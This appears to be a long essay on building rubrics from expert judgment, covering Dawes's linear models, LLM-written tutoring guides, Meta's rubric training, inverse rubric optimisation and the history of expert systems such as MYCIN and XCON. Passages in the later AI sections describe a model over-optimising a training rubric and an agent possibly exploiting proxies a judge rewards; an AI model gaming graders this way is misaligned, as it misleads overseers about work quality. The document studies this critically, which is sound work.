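Dawes's results suggest that the weights captured from an expert's decisions matter surprisingly little. At the University of Oregon, an equation that gave equal weight to students' test scores, their college grades and the selectivity of their college correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of 111 psychology graduate students. An equation with weights fitted by regression correlated 0.38 on students outside the sample used to fit them. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19, though only 23 students had ratings on a comparable scale.

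Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already argued that linear models with random weights beat real judges, provided that each cue counts in the right direction. On Goldberg's psychiatric data, random weights averaged 0.30, weights captured from the psychologists' judgments 0.31, and equal weights 0.34. The psychologists' weights therefore added almost nothing beyond the direction of each scale.

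Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

For rubrics, this is a good reason to have experts score each criterion separately and then add the scores with a formula. But adding scores only works when a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. The FrontierCode maintainers treated some criteria as blockers because readable code can't make up for a patch that breaks the program. A formula with equal weights would allow that tradeoff.

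### The weights that experts claim to use

Researchers have also asked judges to state how much weight they give each cue and compared the answers with the weights inferred from their decisions. In a 1971 review of such studies, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that judges tend to exaggerate the importance of minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. A reviewer might claim to balance eight qualities when two of them predict nearly every verdict. A rubric built on that claim would give too many points for things that hardly affect the reviewer's opinion, a problem SIOP calls distortion.

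The captured weights aren't necessarily right either. If patches with many unnecessary lines also tend to lack tests, very different weights will reproduce the reviewer's scores almost equally well, so the regression can't show which fault the reviewer was reacting to. According to Dawes, fitted weights may also need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal weights on new cases.

Some experts may know their own policy better than they can describe it. In experiments published around 1990, Reilly and Doherty found that many people who described their own weights poorly could still recognize the policy inferred from their judgments when it was shown among other people's. An interviewer could therefore show an expert several inferred standards and ask which one looks familiar.

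### Having a language model write the guide

Regression works only with cues that someone has already chosen and turned into numbers, which rules out most of what a tutor writes to a child. A language model can work from the tutor's actual words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, by four researchers at the University of Minnesota, compares a guide made this way with one made from interviews.

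Both guides are based on a 2024 study of online math tutoring by Wang and colleagues. They had 700 excerpts from conversations with children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a mistake. In one, the tutor said that Mike had 4 cookies and ate 3, and the child answered that he had 10 left. The tutor, a novice, called this a good try and awarded a point. The researchers asked an expert to respond to the same child, and the expert suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

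Wang and colleagues had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors. The interviews produced a guide with three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as "provide a hint" or "simplify the question".

For the rival guide, the Minnesota researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking process from 320 of the conversations, with both the novice's and the expert's replies. A typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and a three-step guide based on the conversations.

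In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to answer the mistakes in 122 other conversations. It also scored the answers from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The table shows the gains over GPT-4o's answers without a guide:

| Source of the answers | Gain over no guide |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the guide from interviews | 0.47 |
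| GPT-4o with a guide it wrote without conversations | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o with a three-step guide from conversations | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o with an unrestricted guide from conversations | 0.72 |
| The human experts themselves | 0.04 |

The unrestricted guide beat the interview guide by a statistically significant 0.25 points (p = 0.004). The three-step version's lead of 0.15 points was not significant, so the format of the guides may account for part of the difference.

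The second study tested the guides on people. The researchers recruited participants online who had never tutored math and kept the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. Each participant received one of the four guides or none, saw three worked examples, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o again scored the replies, this time only for usefulness and caring. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts who had answered the same children. Novices with the interview guide scored 0.43 points below the experts, and those with the unrestricted guide from conversations scored about the same as the experts (0.09 points higher). The other two guides did about as well as the interview guide.

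### How much the tutoring result proves

The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt the scoring. GPT-4o rated the experts' replies almost the same as the replies it wrote without a guide. The experts' replies may have been no better, in which case there was little expertise for either guide to capture. If they were better, the scores did not reflect it, and a guide could raise scores without bringing the teaching any closer to an expert's.

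The researchers checked the scoring against human opinion. Eight undergraduate or doctoral students with an average of about three years' math tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness. The agreement was reasonable, but the 40 replies came from seven sources, so there were too few from each guide to show which one the tutors preferred.

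Most of the improvement was in caring. In the first study, the guide from conversations scored 0.45 points higher than the interview guide on caring and 0.17 higher on usefulness, though the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among the novices, it scored 0.82 higher on caring, again with no significant difference in usefulness. The likely reason is that two of the eight steps in the guide from conversations are about being encouraging, while the interview guide lists encouragement only as one option among many. About 60 percent of the replies from novices who had the guide from conversations opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Expert tutors could surely have told an interviewer that they praise effort, so this gain reflects the layout of the interview guide more than tacit knowledge.

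Free advice from the internet did about as well overall as the guide from conversations. When GPT-4o used Georgia Highlands College's page of general tips on correcting students, its total score was not significantly different, but it scored 0.31 points higher on caring and 0.40 lower on usefulness. With tips from the University of Michigan, the total was again not significantly different, but usefulness was 0.60 lower. These usefulness scores are the best evidence that the model learned something specific to math tutoring from the conversations.

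The benefit of using conversations is less certain with newer models. The researchers repeated the first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The guide from conversations still beat the interview guide, but was not significantly better than the guide each model wrote without any conversations. Tutoring is widely documented, so the models' training may already have covered most of what they could learn from the conversations. A company's unwritten standards would be a better test. By contrast, Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, did better with the interview guide than with any guide it wrote itself.

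The paper presents its results as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. The results are better evidence that one menu of options, drawn from four tutors, made poor instructions. A stronger test would compare the guide derived from conversations to several interview guides written for the same purpose, using expert teachers as judges.

### Teaching a grader to prefer expert work

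AI judges also undervalued expert writing in a test by researchers at Meta. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from each of a number of well-written academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. As judges, the same two models preferred the AI's section in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the AI's section won every time.

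Li and colleagues' solution is to assume that the experts' writing is better and look for a rubric that scores it higher. One model writes rubrics by following a set of instructions. A second model revises the instructions using examples where those rubrics still score the AI's text higher. After several rounds, in five papers kept aside for testing, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the AI sections.

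The early rubrics were mostly checklists of claims, methods and results. They rewarded AI sections for cramming in the whole paper and penalized human authors for leaving things out on purpose. The later rubrics favored economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. A good writer might easily forget to mention this standard, but the researchers obtained it from finished papers without interviewing anyone.

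But the method looks for what separates expert writing from AI writing, which isn't quite the same as what separates good writing from bad, so it could pick up harmless human quirks. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing papers of different quality with GPT-5.6's writing. Well-written papers beat the AI by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37, so the rubrics do seem to track quality to some extent. The method also leaves out anything experts and the AI both do well, just as McClelland's comparison of outstanding and typical executives left out what both groups did well. If experts and the AI both get their facts right, a criterion about facts won't help tell them apart, so the search could drop it.

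A rubric's omissions matter once a model trains on it. Li and colleagues used their rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, to continue stories by prize-winning and other published authors. The model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. When the researchers added a separate reward for matching human sentence lengths and similar features, the average fell to 20 words. The rubric score was 8.2 both times, on a scale where the human authors get 10, so the rubric did not capture the difference.

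Training on a single rubric also had side effects in the paper-writing test. After the first round, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, better than the human authors' 10. But on a second set of rubrics, which Li and colleagues had derived from the model's remaining weaknesses, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before any training. They needed another round of training to repair this. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead train a model against a grader built from a small number of expert judgments, stop when the model begins to over-optimize, and then collect new expert judgments to update the grader.

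When Meta announced its method in September 2026, the researcher Jason Weston claimed that the team had solved "AI slop". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the claim rested on 38 human judgments. The researchers made all of them, preferring the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These margins are large, and the comparisons were blind, but they show only that a medium-sized model improved. Training raised its score on Wikipedia articles from 2.7 to just 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. Li and colleagues partly blame the model used as a judge during training.

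### Discovering a hidden rubric from scores

Sometimes there are no examples of expert work to learn from, only verdicts on one's own attempts, as when a client turns down drafts without saying why. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, tested how well AI agents cope with this. The agent wrote instructions for a smaller model, which used them to compose poems. An AI judge then scored the poems against a rubric that the agent couldn't see, for features inspired by the style of a particular poet. The researchers limited how many scores the agent could ask for and measured its success as:

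(S − B) / (V − B)

S is the average score of poems written with the agent's final instructions, B is the average without any guidance, and V is the average with instructions from a model that can see the rubric. A result of 0 means the agent's instructions didn't raise the average score, and 1 means they raised it as much as the instructions from the model that can see the rubric.

Agents generally did better with more scores, though Claude Fable 5, the best performer on small budgets, stopped improving at the largest budget. In one run, it had 1,000 scores to use on a rubric modeled on Milton, the hardest of the five rubrics. It first compared broad styles and found that high Romantic verse scored 4.1 and free verse 3.0. Then it looked for features that the best poems shared, added them to the instructions, and tested which ones mattered. The final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics,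 closing 91 percent of the gap between B and V.

A human expert's standards would be harder to infer. These rubrics gave partial credit for each feature, so the agent got a hint whenever it found part of the answer, and an AI judge doesn't tire of reading poems. At five minutes each, 1,000 verdicts would take an expert about 83 hours, twice the time FrontierCode's maintainers spent on a task. A high score also doesn't prove that the agent understood the standard. It may have found something that usually accompanies what the judge rewards, which is enough to write poems that score well with this judge but would make a misleading rubric for anyone else.

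### What past decisions leave out

Records of behavior include experts' bad habits along with their skill. If an admissions committee favors applicants from certain colleges for no good reason, a policy inferred from its decisions will too, and more consistently than the committee did. Records also leave out the circumstances. A maintainer who accepted an untidy patch the day before a release may have been short of time, but someone who sees only the accepted patch might conclude that the project tolerates untidy code. Interviewers can ask about such cases, and even an imperfect explanation may prevent that mistake.

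Rare situations are probably the most serious gap, because an expert's judgment is often most valuable there. If one tutoring conversation in 500 involves a child who is too upset to continue, a random sample of 320 conversations has about a 53 percent chance of including no such child ((1 − 1/500)^320). If the sample does include one, the model has a single reply to learn from, which doesn't show whether other experts would have done the same. An interviewer can ask every tutor about the last time a child was that upset.

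## Why did interviewing experts fail to sustain the expert systems of the 1970s to 1990s?

An expert system is a program that reasons from rules obtained from human experts. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers and companies built thousands of them, mostly by interviewing specialists and putting their answers into software. A few of these programs did as well as specialists in tests or saved their owners millions of dollars, but most of the early commercial systems had fallen out of use by 1992. The interviews were only part of the reason.

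### How an answer became a rule

The best-documented expert system is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, collected the group's reports on what had worked and what hadn't. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialists and translated what they said into if-then rules. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives RULE037 as an example. In slightly simpler wording, it runs:

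- If nobody knows the identity of the organism with certainty,
- and its Gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups) is negative,
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in the presence of oxygen,
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how strongly the conditions count for or against the conclusion. To get it, the engineers asked specialists how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew that the conditions were true. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, gives the nearest equivalent in terms of probability, where h is the conclusion and e is the evidence:

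CF ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Suppose a doctor puts the chance that an organism belongs to this family at 50 percent before seeing the laboratory results and 90 percent afterward. The factor is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. In practice, the specialists didn't estimate the two probabilities separately. Their numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an infection untreated, and they needed only four or five levels of certainty.

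*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the book, describes how a user entered a rule in the 1974 version of the program. The user typed the conditions and the conclusion in a restricted form of English. The program asked for a certainty from 1 to 10, converted an answer of 9 to 0.9, and printed its interpretation of the rule for the user to approve. The engineer then reran old cases to check whether the new rule had spoiled any, and discussed the problems with the specialist. When the old cases came out right, the specialist tried new ones until something went wrong, and they started again.

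The group found that specialists could criticize the rules more easily when they had a particular case in front of them, which matches Flanagan's experience of asking for incidents instead of opinions. The hardest part came before any rules existed, when the engineer had to help the specialist settle on the concepts the rules would use. Experts simplify their vocabulary when they talk to newcomers such as the engineer.

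### The bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, probably coined the term "knowledge engineering", according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. He argued that the power of expert systems comes mostly from the knowledge they contain and much less from the sophistication of their reasoning. MYCIN supports this view because it performed well with a simple method of working backward from a goal to the evidence for it. If knowledge matters most, progress depends on how quickly engineers can obtain it. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum lists acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in designing these systems. The field came to call this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

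The Stanford group tried to ease the bottleneck by letting specialists correct the rules without an engineer. A program called TEIRESIAS showed them the reasoning behind a wrong conclusion and helped them fix that reasoning. The group considered the experiment a success, but its infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. Experts seemed to have less time for this work as a subject became more complex, so the engineers had to keep translating for them.

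People recorded skilled work long before expert systems existed. *Eliciting and Representing the Knowledge of Experts* (Hoffman and Lintern, 2006) mentions Diderot's eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*, which explained the secrets of many trades based on interviews and workplace visits. Its readers could use common sense and practice to fill in what the text left out, while an expert system had only its rules.

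### Two systems that worked

MYCIN did well in a careful test. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions with those of nine human prescribers in ten cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. They were the doctors who had treated the patients, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its rules about meningitis chose difficult and varied cases. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

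| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases in which the prescription missed a treatable infection (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
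| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the result shows that it was about as good as the specialists, not better. Yu and colleagues gave MYCIN and the eight Stanford prescribers a written summary of each patient, so someone had already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording, which is the part of the work that Dawes thought experts do best. The group had also drawn on published cases and the records of hundreds of patients, so not all of MYCIN's knowledge came from interviews.

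XCON, also known as R1, was the most famous commercial success. The Digital Equipment Corporation let customers order computers in a huge number of combinations, so someone had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON to do this, and Digital began using it in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. In 1989 Digital's staff estimated that its configuration systems saved more than $40 million a year. The staff had an interest in the program's success, but the company had good reason to notice wrong orders, because a missing cable would stop a customer's machine from working.

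Both programs worked on problems with clear limits. MYCIN chose from a fixed list of organisms and drugs, and XCON chose from a catalog of parts. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) complained in *Expert Systems* that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had encouraged unrealistic expectations of what such programs could do.

### What experts teach and what they do

In 1983, Paul Johnson, who studied medical reasoning, described watching a professor of medicine diagnose patients and attending the professor's classes. The method taught in class was different from the one used in the clinic. The professor already knew this when Johnson pointed it out, and explained that professors don't know how they make a diagnosis but need something to teach, so they invent plausible procedures and hope that students will turn them into effective ones.

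A knowledge engineer who interviewed this professor would probably have heard the classroom version. It would have sounded authoritative, and a second professor who taught from the same books might have confirmed it. The earlier studies of surgeons mostly measured what experts leave out, but this professor replaced the missing part with the classroom version.

One professor's case can't show how common this was. Some experts did supply more than the textbook version. For example, the rules in PUFF, a program that interpreted lung tests, came largely from one specialist, and no textbook of the time contained them.

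Testing rules on real cases exposed part of the problem. The MYCIN group found that the first versions of its rules were often too general, and that the best way to find and correct them was to run cases and check the program's conclusions. This works when a rule gives a visibly wrong answer, but it doesn't reveal a classroom rule that happens to give the right answer on the cases tested.

### Rules without their reasons

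After MYCIN's success, William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, had the same knowledge as MYCIN, which performed as well as specialists. But Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that GUIDON could explain surprisingly little.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolor the teeth. The rule didn't include this reason, so GUIDON could teach students what to do but not why. Without the reason, a rule is also hard to apply to unusual cases. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of Clancey's paper, notes that experts can break a rule in a difficult case because they can think about its justification. A doctor who knows that the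 danger is stained teeth might still give tetracycline to a child whose life depended on it.

Other reasons were hidden in how the engineers had arranged the rules. One rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition had no medical significance. The engineers assumed that children are not alcoholics and added it so that the program would not ask whether a child was one. MYCIN also tried rules in the order they had been entered. It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number, and a student who looked for a diagnostic strategy in that order would be misled.

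Engineers often couldn't record the reasons behind the rules because the doctors couldn't supply them. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, many could not, and others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. Clancey suggests that experts skip the steps between evidence and conclusion because those steps stay the same from one patient to the next.

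In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of a rule's explanation as objective proof that the rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, instead describes it as a rationale, composed afterward, that helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people often construct their reasons after the fact. Such a rationale can help whoever maintains a standard even if it isn't what the expert was thinking.

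### Outside the domain

MYCIN had no general knowledge of the world. Its engineers had to write a rule stating that male patients are not pregnant, because the program might otherwise have prompted users for that information. Its knowledge base did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. When the computer scientist John McCarthy deliberately entered a man as the source of a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, the program accepted the entry.

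McCarthy gave a more serious example. If MYCIN were told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, he said, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first. Any doctor using the program would know to replace the lost fluids, so in practice the error might do no harm. Still, the example shows that MYCIN's good performance on meningitis did not mean it would perform well on a problem that seems closely related.

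The program's way of reasoning had limits too. The Stanford group removed the medical rules from MYCIN and used the remaining framework, EMYCIN, for problems in engineering, tax advice and other parts of medicine. It worked for problems like diagnosis, where the program weighs a fixed set of evidence for and against a list of possible answers. It was poorly suited to planning and to monitoring a patient whose condition keeps changing. Interviewing a better expert wouldn't have helped with those tasks, because the rules had no good way to express what the expert said.

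### The cost of every change

XCON had fewer than 800 rules when Digital started using it. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to a study by Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen. Digital kept releasing new products, and each could require new rules and changes to old ones. XCON still performed well, but its engineers found it increasingly difficult to change, and Digital began to rewrite it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

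The difficulty comes from the way rules affect one another. MYCIN's designers had hoped that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but they found that this was often not so. One reason was that MYCIN combined the certainty factors of different rules. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, both positive, their combined support is:

x + y(1 − x)

MYCIN ignored evidence that did not rise above 0.2, which spared doctors from answering questions about remote possibilities. Two rules that each supported a streptococcal infection at 0.1 gave a total of 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the program would not consider that infection further on their evidence alone. Adding a third rule at 0.1 would raise the total to 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.81 ≈ 0.27, and the program would then consider the infection further. A new rule could therefore change the effect of existing rules,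 even if it was accurate.

Experts sometimes chose their factors with the threshold in mind, so a number that looked like a medical judgment could partly be an adjustment to the program. Anyone who later changed the threshold would have to find the rules whose factors had been chosen this way. The group's best solution was to appoint one person, a "czar", to keep the knowledge base consistent. This person also had to deal with disagreements, because the group had no tool for combining the knowledge of experts who used different concepts.

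### Systems that did not fit the work

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began studying the builders of expert systems in the 1980s and spent several years watching them work in their laboratories. In a 1993 article, she described how they treated knowledge as something an engineer could extract from an expert's head. They generally interviewed a single expert, away from the expert's workplace, and seldom watched anyone do the job, so they missed knowledge that people share with colleagues or show only in practice.

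Forsythe later took part in a project to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. Its designers wanted to give patients more control over their treatment. But in a 1996 article, Forsythe argued that the program reflected doctors' assumptions about what patients ought to know, and might strengthen the doctors' authority instead. The doctors' expertise in migraine didn't extend to knowing what patients wanted to ask.

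The neonatal intensive care unit of a hospital in Leeds had an expert system, ESNIC, that suggested ventilator settings for premature babies. Staff had to copy readings into it by hand from several devices, on top of their other work, which was one reason they stopped using it. A successor, FLORENCE, would read the data automatically. Before finishing it, Baxter, Monk and colleagues studied how it would fit into the unit's work, as they report in *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*. They interviewed eight members of staff about their roles, conducted CDM interviews about ventilator decisions, and watched people use the equipment.

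Baxter and colleagues found that automatic reading would solve one problem but create another. During one ward round, the staff agreed to ignore a baby's blood pressure readings because every other sign suggested that the pressure was normal. A program connected directly to the monitor would have had no record of that decision. FLORENCE did not use blood pressure, but a similar problem could affect the readings it did use. Baxter and colleagues therefore suggested that it prompt staff to check the data before following its advice.

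Alarms were another difficulty because they sounded often in the unit and most stopped without anyone doing anything. An alarm from FLORENCE would normally require someone to make a decision, so staff needed to tell it apart from the rest. The program also had to fit the way decisions moved up from nurses to junior doctors and consultants, so that its advice wouldn't discourage anyone from calling for senior help.

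An interviewer who asked only how to set a ventilator would have learned none of this. FLORENCE's rules came from separate work, and the study was not meant to supply them. The study describes plans made before FLORENCE was in use, so it doesn't show whether staff later accepted the program.

### Which systems survived

In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) claimed that expert systems had made professional work ten to several hundred times faster and had often reduced errors to zero, but admitted that industry's response had been "cautious, slow". He compared the technology to a caged tiger and said nobody yet understood what the bars were made of.

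Two years later, T. Grandon Gill published a survey of the first wave of commercial expert systems, built in the early and middle 1980s. About a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned in the preceding five years. Gill attributed this largely to users who didn't accept the system, developers who left, trouble handing the system over from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities. He found that failure to meet technical or economic goals generally did not explain it.

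MYCIN's history is similar, although it was a research project. Its developers intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its infectious disease rules in 1978. Doctors usually had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, including information already stored on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on expensive machines that wards didn't have. Funding for the medical side ended, and the medical collaborators were leaving. The developers had believed that doctors would adopt a program if it solved a real problem well, but they later called this belief naive.

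Gill's explanation deserves some caution because the survey relied on the memories of people connected with the systems. Vroom's criticism of Herzberg could apply to them too, since it is more comfortable to say that priorities changed than that the program was poor. Organizational and technical causes also overlap. If nobody can maintain a system after its developer leaves, the departure is part of the cause, but the rules must also have been hard for anyone else to understand. Even so, the survey is strong evidence against the idea that most of these systems failed because interviews had produced bad rules, since people stopped using many systems that worked.

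### How the field responded

Some researchers tried to make interviewing more efficient. In 1987, the psychologist Robert Hoffman compared methods of obtaining knowledge from experts, including people who interpreted aerial photographs, by counting the useful statements each method produced per minute of effort. Interviews structured around a first draft of the knowledge produced many more than open-ended interviews, as did special tasks such as working with limited information or on unusually tough cases. Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues found in experiments around the same time that thinking aloud took longer and yielded less than techniques such as sorting cards into groups. A 1995 review by Hoffman, Shadbolt, Burton and Klein recommended combining methods.

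Such counts are a crude measure. Ericsson and Simon had good reasons to think that people who think aloud make fewer things up, so a method that produces fewer statements may produce truer ones. In a count, a textbook fact also has the same weight as the cue that separates an expert from a novice. The comparisons can help someone plan interviews on a limited budget, but they don't show which method leads to a better system.

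Others concluded that engineers should stop thinking of knowledge as something to extract. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, describe a new version of MYCIN that kept the strategy for diagnosis apart from medical facts and from knowledge of causes. A European project called KADS, led by researchers in Amsterdam, made this separation into a general method. The engineer and the expert built a model of the task in layers:

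| Layer | What it contains | Example from MYCIN's subject |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Facts and relationships in the field | Steroids weaken the immune system |
| Inference | The basic steps of reasoning | Going from a symptom to possible causes |
| Task | The order and purpose of those steps | Considering common causes before rare ones |

The project also provided ready-made models of common tasks such as diagnosis, so an engineer could begin with a draft and ask the expert what was wrong with it. A later version, CommonKADS, added a model of the organization, which required engineers to ask who would use the system and how their work would change. This addresses much of Forsythe's criticism. KADS became widely used in Europe, which suggests that engineers found it helpful, but a comparison of finished systems would be stronger evidence.

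A third group of researchers avoided interviews by having programs learn rules from examples. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky published a comparison of the two methods for diagnosing soybean diseases. A plant pathologist supplied one set of rules for 15 diseases, and a program derived another from 290 diagnosed plants. On 340 other plants, the program's rules put the right disease first in 97.6 percent of cases, compared with 71.8 percent for the expert's rules. But experts had chosen the features the program learned from, such as leaf spots and stem damage. The result therefore fits Dawes's conclusion that experts are better at choosing cues than at combining them.

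The MYCIN group lacked the resources to try this. They also thought it would be difficult, because when a program reaches a conclusion through a chain of rules, it is hard to tell which rule caused a mistake. They left that judgment to experts. Learning from data nevertheless became the main direction of research. Leu and Abbass (2018), in *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, find that new interview methods became somewhat rarer after the early 2000s, while people used the existing ones more often. They attribute the change partly to the internet, which generated more records of human activity than any interviewer could handle.

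### From producing the work to recognizing it

MYCIN needed about 450 rules and 1,000 additional facts to prescribe for a small group of infections. The eight specialists who evaluated it needed no written rules to judge its prescriptions. A rubric for judging them would need some written criteria, but these would fit on one page because the rubric wouldn't have to explain how to work out a prescription. It might require that the drugs cover every likely organism, that the patient isn't allergic to them, that the dose suits the patient's age, and that there are no unnecessary drugs.

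They also leave a lot to the judge, who has to know which organisms are likely. Such a rubric would have been useless to a program like MYCIN, but it may be enough for a current language model, which has been trained on a great deal of medical text. The model doesn't need rules stating that men don't produce amniotic fluid or that cholera patients need fluids, and it can follow a criterion that nobody has broken down into conditions. The most demanding requirement of expert systems, that the rules contain everything needed to do the work, therefore mostly disappears for both rubrics and agent instructions, though an agent must still find an answer where a judge only has to assess one.

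However, the model's background knowledge comes from published sources, so it is weakest where an expert's practice departs from them. If a rubric doesn't mention such a departure, the judge may fall back on the textbook view and mark down the better work. This would compound the problem with Johnson's professor, who gave the interviewer the classroom version, because the model would already have learned that version.

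Omissions may also be harder to notice in a rubric than in an expert system. When MYCIN lacked a rule, it could prescribe the wrong drug, and the specialist who saw the prescription would object. A rubric that lacks a criterion gives bad work a good score, and people have less reason to look closely at work that has scored well. Training a model on the rubric makes this worse, as happened when the sentences written by Li and colleagues' model grew longer. A rubric used for training comes closer to producing the work, so it needs some of the completeness that expert systems needed.

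Missing reasons still cause much the same trouble. A language model can probably infer why young children shouldn't take tetracycline, because pharmacology textbooks explain it. But it can't infer why a company's software must keep its records in a certain order if the only reason is that the billing team's program depends on it. Without that reason, the judge can't recognize a harmless exception, and nobody will know to delete the criterion when the billing team changes its program.

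A rubric of 20 criteria is far easier to maintain than 6,200 rules, but its criteria can still affect one another. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a pass mark of 75 percent. A report that fails three of them scores 70 percent and is rejected. If the company then adds two sensible criteria that nearly all reports meet, the same report meets nine of 12, scores 75 percent and passes, although nobody decided to lower the standard. To catch such effects, someone has to rescore old work after every change, as MYCIN's engineers reran their old cases. Gill's survey gives reason to doubt that a company will keep doing this once the people who wrote the rubric have left.

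## Whose judgment should count, and what if experts disagree?

A rubric can be no better than the judgment of the people interviewed for it. Employers and researchers usually pick experts by years in the job, reputation or nominations from colleagues, because measured results are hard to get. These signs of status tend to go together, but the people who have them are often not the ones who do best when their work is measured.

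### Years, reputation and results

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, compared status with accuracy among 123 specialists at six workshops on subjects such as public health, animal disease and ecology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. The ratings people received from colleagues were closely correlated with the ratings they gave themselves (0.85) and rose with years of experience. But the correlation between colleagues' ratings and the size of people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22, where a negative number means the better-regarded people were more accurate. None of these correlations with error was statistically significant.

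These groups had 13 to 25 members and answered five to ten questions, so a modest link between status and accuracy could easily have gone undetected. After the groups discussed the questions and answered again, five of the six correlations were in the expected direction. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but much less than the participants thought.

Choosing experts by experience is no safer. *Systematic review* (2005) covered 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. Of these, 32 found that every outcome got worse with more years in practice, and only one found that every outcome improved. Part of this decline may be generational, since older doctors trained under older guidelines. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (2016) avoided that problem by following the same 170 therapists for an average of almost five years. Their patients improved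 very slightly less as the therapists gained experience, and a 2022 replication found largely no relationship. However, fewer patients dropped out early as their therapists became more experienced. A clinic that measured recovery might therefore choose different experts from one that measured whether patients stayed in treatment.

It is also hard to identify people who get good results without measuring those results. *Multimodal Assessments of Therapist Characteristics Are Largely Unrelated to Patient Outcomes* tested 38 characteristics of 97 therapists and found few links to outcomes, but the therapists differed so little in effectiveness that real links would have been hard to detect.

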